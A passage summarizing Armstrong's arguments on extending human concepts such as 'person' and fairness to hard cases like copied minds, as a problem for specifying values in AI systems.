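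This should work for many disputes, such as how to weigh liberty against the absence of pain, because most people would be happy with a wide range of compromises. Armstrong concedes that it doesn't work when something is good under one extension and bad under another. For example, creating people whose lives are barely worth living raises total wellbeing but lowers the average. Asking people also helps only if they already have a view. Otherwise, their answer may depend on how the system phrases the question.

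People could instead stay close to the cases they understand. In the heavy-tailed example, a search of 100 options did much better than a search of a trillion. People could also avoid creating the hardest cases, for example by banning copies of human minds. A ban would keep "one person, one vote" clear, but people would give up whatever good the copies might have done or enjoyed. A single group that ignored the ban would also bring the problem back.

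Some cases may call for a decision, as when astronomers voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. Armstrong describes legal equality as something people built out of conflicting feelings about fairness, and thinks they might have built something different. If the concept of a person doesn't determine how to count copies of someone, designers who found that concept inside an AI system would still have to choose a rule, as they would with fairness.

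Deciding whether copies can vote would determine who holds power, whereas little depended on whether Pluto was a planet. The town can't settle this by a vote, because it would first have to decide whether the 30 copies could take part. Asking what everyone would want after long reflection has the same problem, since someone would have to decide how many times to count the woman who copied herself.
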